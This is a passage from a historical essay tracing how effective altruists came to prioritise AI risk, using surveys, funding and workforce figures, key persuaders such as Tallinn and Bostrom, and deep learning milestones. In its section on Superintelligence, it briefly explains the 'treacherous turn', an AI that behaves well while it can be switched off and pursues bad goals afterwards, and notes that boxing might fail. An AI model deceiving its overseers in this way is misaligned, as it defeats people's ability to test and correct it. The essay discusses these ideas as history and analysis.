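Leaders of EA organisations ranked the long-term future as the top priority years before the average member did. In August 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders and researchers to compare donations to four community-run funds. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports that the long-term future fund got 11.75 of the 23 votes for most cost-effective, with ties split between funds, and the global development fund got 2.75. The count was 18 to 1 in 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The median answers in 2018 implied that a dollar for the long-term future did about 33 times as much good as a dollar for global development.

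In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed 33 leaders and staff on how the movement should divide its money and people over the next five years. On average, they allocated 54% to long-term causes and 23.5% to causes that mainly help people or animals in the near term. They allocated most of the rest to building the movement and studying which causes matter most.

Most respondents to these surveys were guests at the invitation-only EA Leaders Forum. In 2018, ten of them worked on the long-term future and only two on poverty. A staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism conceded in the discussion of *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* that the 2019 event "did skew longtermist". People who mainly wanted to fight malaria were less likely to be invited. Several commenters thought the results gave a misleading picture of the movement.

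But the guest list does not explain the whole gap. In 2018, 80,000 Hours also contacted people who had considered themselves effective altruists before taking jobs at GiveWell or at charities that the movement recommends. Eleven of them, six working on animal welfare and five on poverty, rated all four funds. By their median answer, the long-term future fund was about three times as cost-effective as the global development fund, even though one would expect this group to favour global development more than anyone. They rated the animal welfare fund highest. The sample is tiny, but it is a fairly tough test of the claim that only a hand-picked group preferred the long-term future.

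According to the 2017 report, most of the leaders had first focused on global development or animals. Many had therefore shifted to AI risk by 2017, at least five years before it matched poverty as a priority among members generally. To explain this gap, 80,000 Hours suggested that the leaders might have spent more time with the arguments, or that they might have been following intellectual fashion and hiring people who agreed with them.

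Whether leaders were ahead of the most committed members is less clear. In 2019, about 450 respondents rated themselves at the top of a five-point engagement scale. Todd found that 48% of them named a long-term cause as most important, close to the 54% of resources that leaders wanted to spend on such causes. Among people in the middle of the scale, the most popular causes were global poverty, at 30%, and climate change, at nearly 20%. Members of the EA Forum, who made up about a fifth of the sample, had been fairly close to the leaders' view since 2017. Leaders and committed members had therefore both changed before anyone measured them separately, so the surveys can't show which group changed first.

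The scale may exaggerate the difference between committed and casual members. Its top level mentions working at an EA-aligned organisation, and many of those organisations work on long-term causes. Someone who gives a fifth of their salary to malaria charities might reasonably rate themselves lower. But a different measure gave a similar result. Members who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also leaned more towards long-term causes than members who had not, even though the pledge began as a way to fight poverty.

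### Money and jobs

Spending did not simply follow opinion. Todd noted that global health still received more money than any other cause in 2019, mainly through GiveWell. When Elsey and Moss asked roughly 600 members in the winter of 2023–24 how they would divide the movement's resources, the average answer was 30% for global health and development, 23% for AI risk, 19% for farmed animals and 16% for other existential risks. Members wanted a smaller share for global health and a larger share for AI than Todd estimated each had received in 2019. The leaders had wanted a larger shift in the same direction.

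Money for building the movement pays for conferences, student groups, careers advice and similar work, so it influences what newcomers hear more than other donations do. A commenter on Elsey and Moss's results cited an estimate that Open Philanthropy supplied 72% of this money, most of it for work that favoured long-term causes. A student who went to an EA conference might therefore have concluded that EA was mainly about existential risk, even though total donations still went mainly to global health.

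Careers also shifted toward AI risk early. In 2019, when AI risk ranked third among members' top priorities, a supplement to Rethink Charity's survey found that members were most often studying or working on AI risk and movement building. This makes sense because a person can donate to malaria charities while working in any job, whereas a field with few researchers mainly needs people.

The whole AI safety workforce remained small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) listed organisations and estimated how many full-time staff at each worked on AI safety.

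| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and campaigning | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

Only five of the roughly 70 technical groups on the list existed by the end of 2014, and one of those was a single researcher. More than 50 started in 2020 or later. So hardly anyone could get a job working on AI risk in 2014, even though hundreds of effective altruists supported that work.

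The growth since 2022 is real but probably smaller than these totals suggest. They imply that the policy workforce grew by about 70% a year, whereas the trend McAleese fitted to the 2025 list shows about 30%, so some of the increase seems to come from a more complete list. Groups that closed before 2025 are also easy to miss, which makes the counts for the early years too low.

The 2025 count has errors in both directions. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, listed at 25, guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The list also omits people who work on safety in ordinary university departments and companies, which may be why the figure in the movement's introduction is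 a few thousand researchers.

These workers also don't all belong to EA. The British, American and European Union government bodies on the list, all founded in 2023 or 2024, account for about 135 of the 1,100 jobs and nearly a fifth of the increase since 2022. The number of workers therefore measures the wider AI safety movement, and only indirectly reflects what effective altruists believed.

### Dropping the label

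As the field grew, some EA organisations concentrated more of their work on AI. Around 2020, 80,000 Hours planned to put about a fifth of its effort into problems outside its main priorities, such as global health and factory farming. On 20 March 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that the organisation would direct its new work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The organisation thought that AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030 and that too few people were working on the risks. It would keep its older advice on other causes online.

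The 2025 announcement changed 80,000 Hours' strategy more than its opinion, since its concern about AI was already years old. When readers objected, the organisation replied that it had long made clear that it considered AI the world's most pressing problem. Its view of how soon AGI might arrive had changed, and so had the amount of time it was willing to spend on anything else.

One critic on the EA Forum saw a wider trend of people who used to call themselves effective altruists now describing themselves only as working on AI safety. The critic thought 80,000 Hours was treating the question of how to do the most good as settled, although comparing causes had always been its main purpose. Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, replied that people and organisations trying to do good have always needed a more immediate goal to aim at. That is true, but it doesn't address the critic's practical worry that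 people who join through AI safety may never learn to compare their cause with others.

MacAskill describes the same trend in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo for a meeting of EA leaders. He writes that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups at universities. Some people now see EA as a "legacy movement" that will fade away, while others want it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill proposes that it should take on problems that AI will create but that safety researchers mostly neglect, such as the welfare of AI systems, the use of AI to seize political power, and the governance of space. He suggests that about 15% of effective altruists should work primarily outside the classic causes for now, rising to 30% or more. Because AI companies have become so valuable, he also expects hundreds of people to have very substantial sums to give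 away, adding billions of dollars in new donations.

MacAskill rejects the idea that he has left EA for AI. He thinks his focus on AI follows from EA principles when the world is changing this fast. Others who work on the same problems have stopped using the EA name. The 2022 scandal over FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, gave them one reason, and the Trump administration's attacks in 2026 may have given them another.

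The surveys become harder to interpret when people stop calling themselves effective altruists. Average concern about AI among those who remain rises when poverty supporters leave and falls when people who care only about AI leave. About 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022 and about 1,850 in 2024, and nobody knows the mix of reasons for the drop. If many of the missing thousand or so had gone to work on AI safety and no longer thought of themselves as effective altruists, the tie in 2024 understates how far the original members had moved. If most had left in disgust at FTX or because they disliked the focus on AI, the tie could overstate the shift.

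### The shift beside the progress of AI

| Date | Effective altruists' priorities | AI milestones at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 71% support work on poverty and 41% work on AI risk | Deep learning has transformed image recognition since 2012 |
| 2015 | Poverty clearly leads the first five-point ratings | A DeepMind program learns to play dozens of Atari games |
| 2017 | Half of leaders' votes go to the long-term future fund; 41% of members put poverty first | DeepMind's AlphaGo has beaten a champion at Go (2016) |
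| 2019 | 41% of members choose the long-term future as their one broad cause; poverty is still the top single cause | OpenAI's GPT-2 writes coherent paragraphs |
| 2020 | AI risk is about level with cause prioritisation, behind only poverty | GPT-3 performs many language tasks from a few examples |
| Late 2022 | AI risk and poverty have the highest ratings; about 400 people work on AI safety | ChatGPT comes out during the survey |
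| 2024 | AI risk and poverty tie for first place | GPT-4 (2023) and the first "reasoning" models |
| 2025 | 80,000 Hours refocuses on AGI; about 1,100 people work on AI safety | AI agents take on longer software tasks |

Nearly everything in this table rises, and any two things that rise for ten years will appear to move together. The surveys are also a year or two apart, and every gap brought new AI systems, books, grants and members, so we cannot tell from a tie in 2024 which of them mattered. The most important gap is between 2014 and 2017, when many leaders had apparently already changed their minds and nobody was surveying them regularly.

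Two other causes in the same surveys show that a match in timing can be misleading. When COVID-19 arrived, the share of members who called biosecurity, which includes preparing for pandemics, a top priority rose only from 4% in 2019 to 6% in 2020. If news drove members' priorities, the rise should have been much larger. Biosecurity's average rating had risen by 2022 but fell again by 2024. Animal welfare has risen fairly steadily since 2015, as AI risk has, although nothing comparable to the arrival of deep learning happened to farmed animals. Some of the rise in concern about AI may therefore have happened for reasons unrelated to AI.

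## What did individual persuaders, books and meetings achieve?

Many leaders of the movement had apparently come to take AI risk seriously before anyone surveyed them regularly, so the best evidence of how this happened comes from later accounts by them and people around them. One of the fullest accounts concerns Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and became one of the main funders of work on AI risk.

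### From Yudkowsky to Tallinn to Cambridge

In 2007, two years after selling his Skype shares, Tallinn came across an online essay in which Yudkowsky predicted that superintelligent machines would end human civilisation. He found that Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand other pieces. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn wrote a program to collect them, put them in order and format them for his phone, and then spent most of a year reading them. He then emailed Yudkowsky to offer help. They met in 2009 in a café near San Francisco and talked for four hours, and Tallinn then wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

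In an interview with the online magazine Edge, Tallinn recalled being struck by the argument that powerful AI would not turn out well by default, so somebody had to work at it. He considered inequality and global warming important but did not think he could make much difference to them. He acted on existential risk because he thought he could help a lot where hardly anyone was working, first by lending his reputation to the arguments.

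Nothing in Tallinn's account depends on a new result in AI, and he was reading several years before deep learning's first big successes, so this is a very clear case of persuasion. But he was also an unusually receptive reader, with money, free time and a programmer's habit of thinking about machines that follow instructions literally. Yudkowsky had less success with Karnofsky. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, he told Karnofsky that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem of friendly AI, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". Karnofsky did not accept AI as a real risk until more than a year later, after Bostrom had published his book on the subject.

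Tallinn went on to persuade others. In the summer of 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as of heart disease or cancer. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he already knew Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone with "their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business". Price was about to move to Cambridge, where he knew the cosmologist Martin Rees, who had long warned about the dangers of biotechnology. He introduced Tallinn to Rees, and in 2012 the three of them founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, with nearly $200,000 from Tallinn.

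Price's story is the closest this history comes to an experiment in which the argument stays the same and only the messenger changes. The messenger mattered a great deal. Tallinn's reputation seems to have persuaded Price to consider the idea, although Tallinn's expertise was in internet telephony and gave him no special knowledge of how AI would develop. Price still decided for himself how much to believe, and wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn. His own argument was that human intelligence had evolved under tight constraints, such as the brain having to fit through the birth canal and run on about 1,000 calories a day. Machines would face different constraints and might do much better, and he saw no compelling reason to be confident that the change would go well for people.

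Tallinn used this approach deliberately. The Cambridge centre also studies climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons. He described these subjects to Popular Science as "gateway drugs", hoping that people drawn in by a more familiar danger would become interested in AI and stay.

### Ord, MacAskill, Shulman and Beckstead

It is harder to show who persuaded whom in Oxford. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can together while Bostrom ran an institute in the same city. The member who asked the EA Forum for the history of the longtermist turn supposed that Ord had convinced MacAskill. That may be true, but MacAskill recalls a slower and more complicated change. In 2022 he wrote that he had at first found the idea of affecting the long-term future too wild to be true.

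MacAskill attended the seminars that Bostrom held in 2012 and 2013 while writing *Superintelligence*. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said they had frustrated him because the subject seemed "pie-in-the-sky" and he did not expect the work to have much impact. He now says he was proved wrong about the impact, but that does not mean the seminars convinced him. He came to value the book. When the podcaster Tim Ferriss asked him for influential books in a later interview, Ferriss noted that they had already discussed *Superintelligence* and Singer's *Practical Ethics* in their previous one.

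When 80,000 Hours asked MacAskill why he had reoriented his work towards AI, he first cited the "crazy advances" in the technology. He had previously argued that people today were unlikely to be living at an especially important moment in history, because so many other moments were possible and the pace of technological progress had been stable for a century. Over the following years he informally compared the predictions of people who expected such broad trends to continue with those of people who reasoned about the underlying mechanisms. He thought the people who looked at mechanisms had made better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI. By 2025 he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years.

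MacAskill was therefore a longtermist, and knew the case for AI risk, for about a decade before he made AI his main work. Persuasion may explain his longtermism, but he attributes his later move to AI largely to what AI systems had begun to do. His informal scorecard is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he kept no formal record, which he regrets, and people remember successful predictions more easily than failed ones.

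Shulman's and Beckstead's writings are better documented than their conversations. In 2007 Shulman set out an agenda on the utilitarian forum Felicifia that closely resembled what people later called longtermism. Beckstead helped to start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010 and was already studying existential risk. In 2013 he, Singer and Matt Wage published *Preventing Human Extinction*, which presented the subject to an audience that knew Singer for his arguments about poverty. Beckstead later worked at Open Philanthropy, and Shulman advised it. Both were well placed to persuade people who controlled a great deal of money, but that does not show how many they persuaded. The best evidence is Karnofsky's detailed account of his own change of mind.

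### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. In it Bostrom assembled two decades of scattered argument, much of it his own and Yudkowsky's, into one long case:

- People could create an intelligence far above their own by several routes, including AI and the detailed simulation of a human brain, so an obstacle on one route would not rule it out.
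- Once a machine reached roughly human level, its abilities might rise very quickly.
- The project in the lead might then get so far ahead that it, or its machine, could decide the future of the world.
- Unless somebody took great care, the machine's goals would probably conflict with human values, as Bostrom and others had already argued.
- It would therefore be very dangerous to build such a machine before knowing how to give it good goals.

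To analyse the second step, Bostrom used a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose the machine does most of the research itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and the machine improves at a steady pace. The formula shows what people who disagree about an intelligence explosion should be arguing about, but it doesn't settle the argument, because nobody could measure recalcitrance. Bostrom could only offer reasons to think that it might be low around human level.

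Bostrom also explained why ordinary testing might not help. Engineers normally test a machine while it is weak and release it if it behaves well. But a machine that had bad goals and understood its situation would have a reason to behave well while people could still switch it off, and to act on those goals once they could not. He called this a "treacherous turn". This idea answers the objection that people would notice a dangerous machine in time. But if good behaviour is no evidence of good goals, it is hard to say what observation could reassure a worried person.

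Much of the rest of the book examines possible solutions and how they might fail. Telling a machine to make people smile, for example, might lead it to paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Locking it in a box might fail, as Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments had suggested. Bostrom thought that people would eventually have to give the machine the right motives, but that nobody knew how to.

Rees and Stuart Russell, who had co-written the leading AI textbook, endorsed the book on publication. In early August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Neuron Makers, an online history of AI, notes that Musk had made similar remarks before, almost in passing, and that Bostrom gave him a structure and vocabulary for his unease. It adds that Musk repeated the argument's fears without its scholarly support, which annoyed many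 AI researchers. Bill Gates also recommended the book, as did Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who wrote in February 2015 that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject.

### Why Bostrom succeeded where MIRI had not

Readers of LessWrong would have recognised most of this. In *The AI Safety Landscape* (December 2016), Peter, a blogger who had endorsed *Astronomical Waste* nine years earlier, tried to explain why these ideas had suddenly found an audience. He recalled that two and a half years before, Yudkowsky had complained, somewhat plausibly, that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risks from AI. Yet at the 2016 EA Global, the movement's main conference, one of MIRI's talks was hard to tell apart from a talk by someone with mainstream AI credentials.

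Peter credited *Superintelligence* with catalysing a large part of the change. The book had greatly increased the number of people willing to express concern. It had done little to alter discussions among people who already cared about the subject, which mildly disappointed him. He suggested that it looked academic and neutral enough for people to feel comfortable citing it, whereas similar arguments from Yudkowsky and MIRI had lacked academic prestige.

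On this explanation, some people who seemed to have been persuaded were already worried about AI and now felt able to say so. For example, someone might have worried privately since 2010 but first said so in 2015, when they could cite an Oxford philosopher. The effect on others could still be large, because people judge how reasonable a worry is partly by who else admits to it.

Prestige cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Bostrom already ran an Oxford institute and had been publishing on superintelligence for years. A book reaches more readers than a journal article, and the timing of this one also helped. Google had bought DeepMind, a company that openly aimed to build general AI, in January 2014, so people who read the book that summer could see large companies paying for the technology Bostrom was warning about.

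Peter gave some credit to other changes. MIRI had moved closer to how mainstream researchers expected AI to reach human level, while the new laboratory OpenAI seemed to be quietly moving towards MIRI's concerns. He thought the researcher Paul Christiano deserved some of the credit for both shifts. He also noted that MIRI had received a big grant from Open Philanthropy while donations from its usual supporters had stagnated. He guessed that people had given more readily when they saw themselves as one tribe facing another, and that this motive had weakened as the divide disappeared. This is one sympathetic observer's interpretation, but he gave it only two years after the book and was disappointed in the book.

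### The Puerto Rico conference

In 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, convened a panel at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of AI. Its members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of large-scale loss of control over machines. Six years later a similar group of researchers met people who took both possibilities very seriously, and the outcome was much more favourable to their concerns.

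The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, held the meeting in Puerto Rico in early January 2015 and kept journalists out. Attendees included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Price, Ord, Russell, Musk, the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI later that year. Tallinn told Edge that a forthcoming research agenda would represent a consensus between the AI safety community and AI researchers. He said it would list work needed to make AI beneficial that companies did not necessarily have a commercial reason to do.

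Shortly after the conference, the institute published the agenda with an open letter, which thousands of people eventually signed, including Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers. The letter was mild: it described the potential benefits of AI as huge, recommended research into making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, and did not mention extinction. The agenda covered self-driving cars, unemployment and autonomous weapons as well as the control of superintelligent machines. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival, signed the letter. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer agreed with Bostrom. But the signatures do show that by 2015 a prominent researcher could sign alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky without embarrassment, which had not been obvious a few years earlier.

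Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund research. That was more than four times what Thiel's foundation and Tallinn together had given MIRI, which Popular Science reported in 2018 as $1.6 million and over $600,000 respectively. In July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, most of them at universities, so a graduate student could now work on AI safety without joining an organisation like MIRI.

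It's hard to tell how much the conference changed anyone's mind. The organisers had invited people who were at least willing to discuss the subject, and several had already read the book or helped to promote it. Musk had been worried for some time and might have given the money anyway. But the meeting brought together donors, people worried about AI and people building it, with a document to agree on, and within weeks there was a fund that researchers could apply to.

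### What longtermists say influenced them

Open Philanthropy made the most careful attempt to measure such influences. Between September and November 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel invited 242 people to complete a long survey about how they had come to do longtermist work, and 217 did. They chose people whose careers they or their advisers thought would probably be unusually valuable to the world, and paid $200 to each person or to a charity of that person's choice.

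Respondents first listed anything in their lives that had increased the good they expected to do, then picked the four most important items. Later they rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places connected with the movement. An influence got 10 points if it had helped a lot, 3 if it had helped and 1 if it had helped slightly, with matching negative scores if it had hindered them. Respondents also named the three influences on the list that had helped them most. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose divided the credit as follows.

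| | Credit among the 34 listed influences | Credit when individual people are included |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Direct contact with specific people | not on the list | about 30% |
| Books, blogs and other writings | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Local groups and discussion sites | 10–20% | about 10% |

The works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer were among the most important influences, alongside organisations such as 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some people not mainly known as writers had influence comparable to that of organisations, by giving advice and making introductions. This suggests that particular people mattered a great deal.

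But the 30% for personal contact is a share of only the answers that Rose could assign to a named person, organisation, piece of writing or group, which were about 38% of the total. Conversations with specific people therefore accounted for about 11% of everything respondents listed among their most important influences. Many of the other answers were about things like a supportive family or an altruistic temperament. Credit was also less concentrated than the organisers had thought it might be. The highest-rated influences scored about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than a tenth of the total, whereas before the survey the organisers would have found it plausible for a few efforts to have had more than 100 times the effect of the others.

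Rose asked mainly what had made people more useful, which is different from what had convinced them that AI was dangerous. Somebody who already feared AI might give 80,000 Hours 10 points for helping them find a job. Some respondents worked on preventing pandemics or building the movement rather than on AI. None of the 34 listed influences was a result in AI research, so someone who had changed career because AlphaGo frightened them could say so only in the open questions.

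The results also cover the wrong period to explain how the leaders changed. Rose and Zabel looked for people whose prospects had risen since mid-2017, and Rose thinks most of the influences they recorded date from 2015 to 2018. Bostrom's seminars and Tallinn's meeting with Yudkowsky were much earlier. People who heard the arguments and walked away were largely missing, so the results are poor evidence of how persuasive the arguments were to a typical listener.

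Open Philanthropy was studying a field it funded, and the respondents knew this. Their answers were not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, and some of them presumably hoped for its grants. It ranked first or second among the influences when the form listed it by name, but 13th or 15th when respondents had to think of influences themselves. Rose recommended mostly ignoring its ranking, partly because people may have been giving it credit for funding other organisations on the list. The size of the gap is still a reason to be cautious about the prompted answers in general.

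These respondents were also unusual members. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), 61% of respondents had studied at one of 15 top universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working on one. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received around half of all the credit that respondents gave to local groups. Such a selective network may well have won over a few influential people long before it changed the movement's average opinion.

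### How the warnings helped to build AI

Persuasion and progress in AI overlap as explanations, because people who worried about AI helped fund and found some of the laboratories that later produced the most striking progress.

In August 2010 Hassabis, then 34, spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, about ways to build general AI. According to a profile on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website, he hesitated just before saying "AGI", as if he had only just realised how ambitious it sounded. Hassabis was looking for investors, and Thiel was paying for the conference. According to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, the two were introduced through the event.

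Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for a year. He knew Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the bishop and the knight have the same value but quite different strengths. According to Business Insider, Thiel agreed to see him the next day with his co-founders, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and later invested about $2.25 million. It was DeepMind's first significant investment. Tallinn played a smaller part than people sometimes suggest. In a comment on the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that he had not joined the first round. His fund invested in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

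Fear of AI played a more direct part in the founding of OpenAI. Musk, who had also invested in DeepMind, was alarmed that Google's co-founder Larry Page thought it "speciesist", or prejudiced in favour of one's own species, to worry about AI replacing humanity. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, recounts that Hassabis hoped to keep powerful AI safe by gathering the best developers into a single team. He invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to Mallaby, they used what they heard there about DeepMind's plans to help set up a competitor.

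OpenAI's founders were motivated partly by ambition and a dislike of Google's dominance, but they also expressed concern about safety, in private as well as in public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI that December.

DeepMind and OpenAI produced most of the systems, from AlphaGo to GPT-4, that people pointed to between 2015 and 2023 as evidence that AI was advancing faster than expected. OpenAI existed partly because its founders had already been persuaded that AI was dangerous, so if ChatGPT convinced someone of the danger, that was an effect of earlier persuasion as well as of technical progress. OpenAI was also one of the stronger influences in Open Philanthropy's survey, mainly because it employed some of the respondents. When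 former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, Tallinn led its first investment round in 2021, but he turned down a board seat because he thought it would conflict with his work for the Future of Life Institute.

AI would probably still have advanced without the people who worried about its risks. A group at the University of Toronto achieved the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and researchers at Google published the network design behind the GPT models in 2017. Neither result depended on anybody's fear of AI. DeepMind might also have found another first investor. A reasonable guess is that they made some of the progress happen sooner and made it more visible, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

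### Would others have made the case?

The basic argument would probably have found other advocates. Wiener, Good and Posner had each reached parts of it independently of Yudkowsky, and Bostrom had predecessors too. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), Ord says that *The End of the World*, a 1996 book by the philosopher John Leslie, partly inspired Bostrom to work on existential risk. Rees published a book about threats to humanity's survival in 2003. In May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence* came out, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek warned in a newspaper article that people were not taking the risks of superintelligent AI seriously enough. As the technology improved, someone well known would surely have written a successful book about its dangers.

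It is less clear that somebody else would have done what Tallinn did. Few rich people in 2009 would have spent a year reading an unknown writer's blog posts, and fewer would then have funded 11 organisations with different approaches to the problem. Without him, the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute might have started years later or not at all, and the Puerto Rico conference that Musk attended might not have happened. The arguments came from several independent sources, but the early money and institutions depended on a few people who knew one another.

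The survey's even spread of credit is consistent with this. MacAskill helped to found 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which also ranked among the top influences and closed in April 2024 (Ough 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*). When a student credits one of these organisations for careers advice or a conference, some of that credit belongs to its founders. A respondent in 2020 could easily owe a great deal to Tallinn without having heard of him.

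The Forum member who imagined sending Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom to different countries suggested that Singer might be a real-life version of the experiment. Singer shared much of their moral outlook but worked far from Oxford, and he is still best known for his work on poverty and animals. He knew the arguments, having co-written the 2013 essay on extinction with Beckstead, and he agreed that reducing the risk was important, but he did not make it the centre of his work. Perhaps daily contact with people who worried about AI would have changed that. But he was also a generation older and had spent some forty years on other causes, so his example does not show how much living away from Oxford mattered.

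## How did deep learning progress change estimates of when advanced AI would arrive?

Like MacAskill, others credit advances in AI for their change of focus, and they tend to name the same few results. The scores impressed them, but they were often more struck by how little knowledge the programmers had built into the systems.

### Images, Atari and Go

Each year from 2010, research teams competed to write the program that best recognised what was in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A program could make five guesses about each picture and failed if none was right. The best team failed on 28.2% of pictures in 2010 and 3.6% in 2015, according to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A trained human failed on 5.1%. The error rate typically fell by about 3 percentage points a year, but it fell by 9.4 points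 in 2012, when the Toronto group entered a deep neural network. Older programs had relied on people to work out which edges and textures mattered. The network learned them from examples, using a method that most of the field had dismissed.

DeepMind's Atari system surprised people with the range of games it could play. It received only the screen's pixels and the score, and DeepMind used the same program and settings for all 49 games. By 2015 it had reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them.

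Go has too many possible positions for a program to play well by checking moves far ahead, as chess programs do, and many researchers had expected machines to need another decade to master it. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions by studying human games and playing against itself. It won 8 of 10 games against a professional in October 2015 and 4 of 5 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether AlphaGo's early success should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware had gone into it.

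Karnofsky's list is a reasonable guide to what moved specialists, since his technical advisers picked results that had impressed academic researchers. They left out self-driving cars and the victory of IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which had impressed the public more. Karnofsky cared most that one fairly simple method was working on pictures, games and speech. In speech, the error rate in transcribing a standard set of phone calls fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. Human-level AI is probably very far away if every human skill needs its own method, but he thought one to three more breakthroughs as important as deep learning might be enough if a few general methods cover most skills. At the time, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

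### Same results, different conclusions

In one afternoon in late 2012, an AI researcher cut his estimate of the time until advanced AI from about a century to a couple of decades. He was watching an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, the leader of the Toronto group. Three years earlier, a professor had told him that neural networks didn't work. He saw that one had now won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and that another could write text one letter at a time. The text was mostly incoherent, but it contained invented words that sounded real.

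The next year he joined a deep learning group in Montreal. When he told his labmates over drinks that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy. They knew the results at least as well as he did, but the results hadn't worried them and, as he recalls, they had hardly thought about where the work might lead. He had been convinced of AI's importance years before and had come across arguments online that it could cause extinction, so the results changed his mind about when this might happen.

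In 2016, LessWrong readers disagreed about how much AlphaGo's win should change estimates of when advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky argued that the win was a reason to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI before 2050. A reader who worked in machine learning replied that it should bring anyone's estimate forward very little. This reader called Go a toy problem because it leaves out the hardware, laws and economics that make real machines so hard to build, and considered self-driving cars more interesting. The same reader complained that people were changing their opinions because Yudkowsky had told them to. Others denied this, and one said that Yudkowsky had made a good argument about why the result mattered and that they were responding to it.

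The sceptic was right that a win at Go showed little about the physical world. But Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that he was impressed less by AlphaGo's victory than by its methods, which were general. More important for this history, people needed an argument to interpret the result, and the argument came from Yudkowsky, who had worried about AI for over a decade.

Advocates soon used the new results in their arguments. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites the Atari system and AlphaGo near the beginning. It presents DeepMind's ability to move between tasks without designing a new system each time as a sign of general ability. In January 2018 its author added a note about AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games and after 40 days beat its already superhuman predecessor 100–0.

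But the essay's conclusion did not depend on this news. The essay argued that AI could deserve serious concern even if it were a century away, because nobody knew how long making it safe would take. If AI research stalled, scientists might eventually copy a human brain in software instead. The essay also warned that recent progress might come from a few limited insights, and that a disappointing decade could lead people to dismiss the danger too soon. New results made the case more vivid and urgent, but someone who already accepted Bostrom's arguments could have written most of the essay in 2010.

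### What AI researchers expected

If AI progress shortened timelines, AI researchers should have been among the first to notice. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, as deep learning was taking off, and 170 answered. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

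The well-known 2040 figure reflects who answered the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, including one for people trying to build general AI. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050 among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

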